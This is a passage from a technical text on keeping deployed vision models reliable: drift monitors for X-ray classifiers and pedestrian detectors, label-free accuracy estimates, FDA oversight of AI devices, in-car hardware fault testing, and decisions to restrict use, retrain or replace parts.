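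The drift test also missed some changes in the patient population. With 4,000 images in each batch, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. With 500 images, it did not detect even a large increase in male patients. A clinic that takes 50 X-rays a day needs 80 days to collect 4,000. The team did not correct for repeated tests, so a single alarm in these experiments is weak evidence of drift.

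#### Alarms without harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed that a monitor can correctly detect drift that has no effect on a model's outputs. They altered the intermediate features of two public X-ray classifiers only in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor that compared features raised an alarm in all six tests, and one that compared outputs raised none.

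They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in contrast. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average shift in the output probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. But it predicted the loss in AUC less accurately than assuming the average loss every time, and a feature-based measure predicted that loss best.

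The changes were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the quality the researchers had required beforehand, but two better networks gave the same basic result. On these networks, the feature monitor also missed all six cases in which the researchers deliberately shifted the outputs, so a team should run both kinds of monitor. Badea and colleagues suggest that a feature alarm justifies checking the equipment and image processing, while an alarm tied to harm can justify human review or a return to an earlier version.

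### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the confidence scores. In the earlier calibration example, the detector returned 1,000 boxes with an average confidence of 0.81. In dry weather, 80.4% of the boxes were correct, so the estimate was good. In snow, the scores were the same, but only 61.7% of the boxes were correct.

A refined version uses labelled reference data to find a cutoff where the share of scores above it equals the accuracy. It then reports the share of new scores above that cutoff as the estimated accuracy. This can correct for a network that is always overconfident by a similar amount, but it would also report 80.4% in the snow, because the scores are identical. Both methods assess only the boxes that the detector returns, so neither counts the pedestrians the detector misses.

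Estimates become more reliable if the team knows what kind of shift has occurred. Suppose a patch classifier flags 90% of patches that show pedestrians and 5% of those that don't. Under label shift, these two rates stay the same and only the share of pedestrian patches, *s*, changes. If the classifier now flags 13.5% of all patches, then

0.90s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.135, so s = 10%

From this, the team can calculate that two thirds of the flagged patches really show pedestrians, compared with 95% when half of all patches did.

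Now suppose that fog arrives and the classifier finds only half of the pedestrians, while *s* is still 10%. It flags 9.5% of patches, and the same formula gives *s* = 5.3%. The team would conclude that the number of pedestrians had fallen by nearly half, when in fact the classifier was missing them.

No method can avoid this problem for every kind of shift. If the carmaker decides that scooter riders now count as pedestrians, the network's accuracy falls even though the images and its outputs stay the same. Any calculation based only on images and outputs therefore gives the same result before and after the change. Rabanser and colleagues note more generally that, without further assumptions, a shift can reduce performance by any amount.

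Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Badea and colleagues tried this, but their error models explained only about 6% and 8% of the variation between images. They consider their experiment a weak test of the approach.

Labelling a small random sample is often the better choice. With 1,000 independent boxes, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 80% to 62%. To find missed pedestrians, people have to check whole images as well as boxes. The sample also has to match the current mix of conditions. A team that always labels 95 day encounters and 5 night encounters will miss the effect of more night driving. A drift alarm can alert the team that the sample needs to change.

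### Regulators and monitoring in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has so far mostly asked questions about this kind of monitoring. *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) is an FDA request for public comment and states that it is not guidance. In it, the agency writes that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asks what should trigger a closer evaluation and how organisations define and respond to a loss of performance.

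In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, not guidance, on devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, the options include repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of outputs, and monitoring for drift. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards is stronger. This is risky if the monitoring relies on label-free methods, which can miss changes that nobody tested before approval.

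Firmer rules may follow. The FDA aims to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on lifecycle management of AI devices during the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

The FDA has also hired the safety nonprofit ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals. ECRI (2026) announced the award on 3 December. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is still seeking hospitals to take part, and that its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also covers AI and has begun to receive reports. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when a device goes wrong.

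### Testing hardware in service

Drift tests are a poor way to find a failing chip. If one car in a thousand has a defective chip, its errors hardly affect the fleet's averages, so each car has to test its own hardware.

**Periodic self-tests** use circuits built into the chip to feed fixed patterns into the logic and memory and compare the results with stored ones. They usually run when the car starts. *Special Session* (Angione, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on data-centre hardware, explains that these tests can miss defects such as small delays because the patterns use the circuits differently from real software and don't test how the circuits interact at full speed.

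In one simulation of a floating-point unit, factory-style test patterns found 98.6% of stuck-at faults but only 94.9% of faults that make a signal arrive late. Adding random calculations raised detection of these delay faults to 96.1%, which still left 2,658 undetected. Delay faults matter in ageing hardware because worn circuits tend to slow down before they fail completely.

**Known-answer tests** run the detector on stored images and compare its outputs with the stored correct outputs. They use the same circuits in the same way as normal driving. The software should also compare some intermediate values, because later layers can mask an error in earlier ones. Passing shows only that the detector works correctly on those images under the test conditions.

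Detecting intermittent faults requires repeating the test many times. If a defect corrupts one run in 10,000, the car needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of detecting it, which takes 17 minutes at 30 runs a second. The car should repeat the test when the chip is cold, hot and under heavy load, since some defects appear only at certain temperatures and voltages.

Some defects cause errors too rarely for known-answer tests to find them. The typical defective accelerator at Google gave one wrong output in about 45 days of continuous checking. A car that ran tests for ten minutes a day would take 18 years on average to detect one. Known-answer tests are therefore better at finding defects that often affect the detector's calculations, which are also the more dangerous ones.

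Angione and colleagues describe two systems that Meta uses to test machines in its data centres. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of production, and Ripple runs light tests alongside normal work. Carmakers could copy this approach by running long tests while a car is parked and short ones between frames.

**Error logs** record corrected memory errors, restarts and temperatures. They don't record silent errors, but they can show the conditions under which those errors occur. Soft errors should be scattered over different addresses and cars. Repeated errors at one address suggest a permanent memory fault. Errors that occur only above a certain temperature suggest an intermittent fault, and an error rate that climbs over months suggests ageing.

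Suppose cars average one corrected error a year. If errors were random, a fleet of one million would have a car with six or more errors in one month only about once in 200 years. Such a car almost certainly has a defect, even if it has passed every self-test.

### Finding the cause of a sudden drop

Suppose one car suddenly reports half as many pedestrians as other cars on the same roads. The engineers should save the logs, some raw images with their outputs, and a copy of the weights in memory before anyone restarts the car, because restarting reloads the weights and can erase the evidence of a flipped bit.

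1. **Replay the same images on another device.** It must have the same software version and the correct weights. If its outputs differ from the saved ones by more than normal rounding, the car's computer probably made an error. If they match, the computer handled those images correctly.
2. **Run a known-answer test on the suspect computer.** The engineers run it once as the car arrived and again after reloading the weights. If it fails only the first time, a stored weight was probably corrupted. If it fails both times, the fault is probably permanent. If it passes both times although the replay differed, the fault was transient or intermittent, and the engineers should repeat the test at other temperatures.
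3. **Check the sensor.** The replay cannot reveal a dirty lens, because the dirt is already in the recorded images. Averaging several thousand images from different roads helps: the scenery blurs, while mud, scratches and dead pixels stay in the same place. The engineers can then clean the lens and photograph a test chart.
4. **Examine the data.** If the computer and camera are sound, the team compares the images with the reference window, separately for each place and type of weather, and labels a sample.

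The order suits a problem in one car. If detections change in thousands of cars on the same day, the team should first check for a software update or a change in the weather, since either is more likely than thousands of broken chips. Finding one cause does not rule out another, so the team should check after the repair that detections have returned to normal.

Some of this can run automatically in the car. Angione and colleagues propose repeating a calculation when a layer's values look suspicious. If the second result is normal, the fault was transient and the car can continue, but if it is still wrong, the system stops. A car's software should reload the weights before the system stops, because repeating the calculation doesn't correct a flipped bit in a stored weight.

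### Restricting use, retraining and replacing parts

Restricting use is quick and easy to reverse, so it needs less evidence than the other two. Suppose the target at night is at most one missed pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, and a labelled sample of 1,000 contains four misses. A detector that met the target would miss four or more only about 2% of the time. That is enough evidence to stop automated driving at night while the team collects more data. Health Data Management adds that someone must be responsible for deciding when a suspended device is safe to use again.

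Retraining makes sense when labels confirm that performance has dropped and the images still contain the information the detector needs, but collecting examples and repeating the tests takes time. Lin and Lee describe an alternative that leaves the network unchanged. Software chooses a series of image corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, to bring the input closer to the training data. In tests on image classifiers, this recovered part of the lost performance. The corrections become part of the component, so they need testing too.

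The workshop should replace a chip that keeps failing known-answer tests after its weights have been reloaded, and a camera whose images stay damaged after cleaning. It is harder to decide whether to replace a chip with an intermittent fault, because it may pass every test in the workshop. For a part that controls braking, repeated errors in the log are enough reason to replace it.

Every repair or update can invalidate some of the earlier evidence.

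| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | Accuracy in all conditions, including those that had not drifted; fault injection; monitor limits; critical closed-loop scenarios |
| New confidence threshold | Missed and invented objects in each condition; fault injection near the new threshold; closed-loop scenarios |
| New camera model | Changed-data tests with the new camera; false alarms of the monitors |
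| New chip model | Raw fault rate; fault injection; timing; known-answer tests |
| New compiler or number format | Accuracy; fault injection; timing; known-answer tests |
| Replacement part of the same model | Self-tests, known-answer tests and camera calibration |

New weights also change the correct answers for the known-answer test and the features that the drift test compares. The team has to run the new network on the stored test images and the reference window, or both tests will raise alarms on healthy cars.

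The FDA's discussion paper considers managing updates through predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer agrees certain changes with the regulator in advance and can then make them without a new application. Such plans would also suit cars. The paper also describes evaluating a device before approval through shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a live workflow without affecting patient care. A carmaker could test an update similarly by running the old and new detectors side by side, letting only the old one control the brakes, and having people label the images on which the two disagree. People would also need to label a random sample, because both detectors may miss the same pedestrians.
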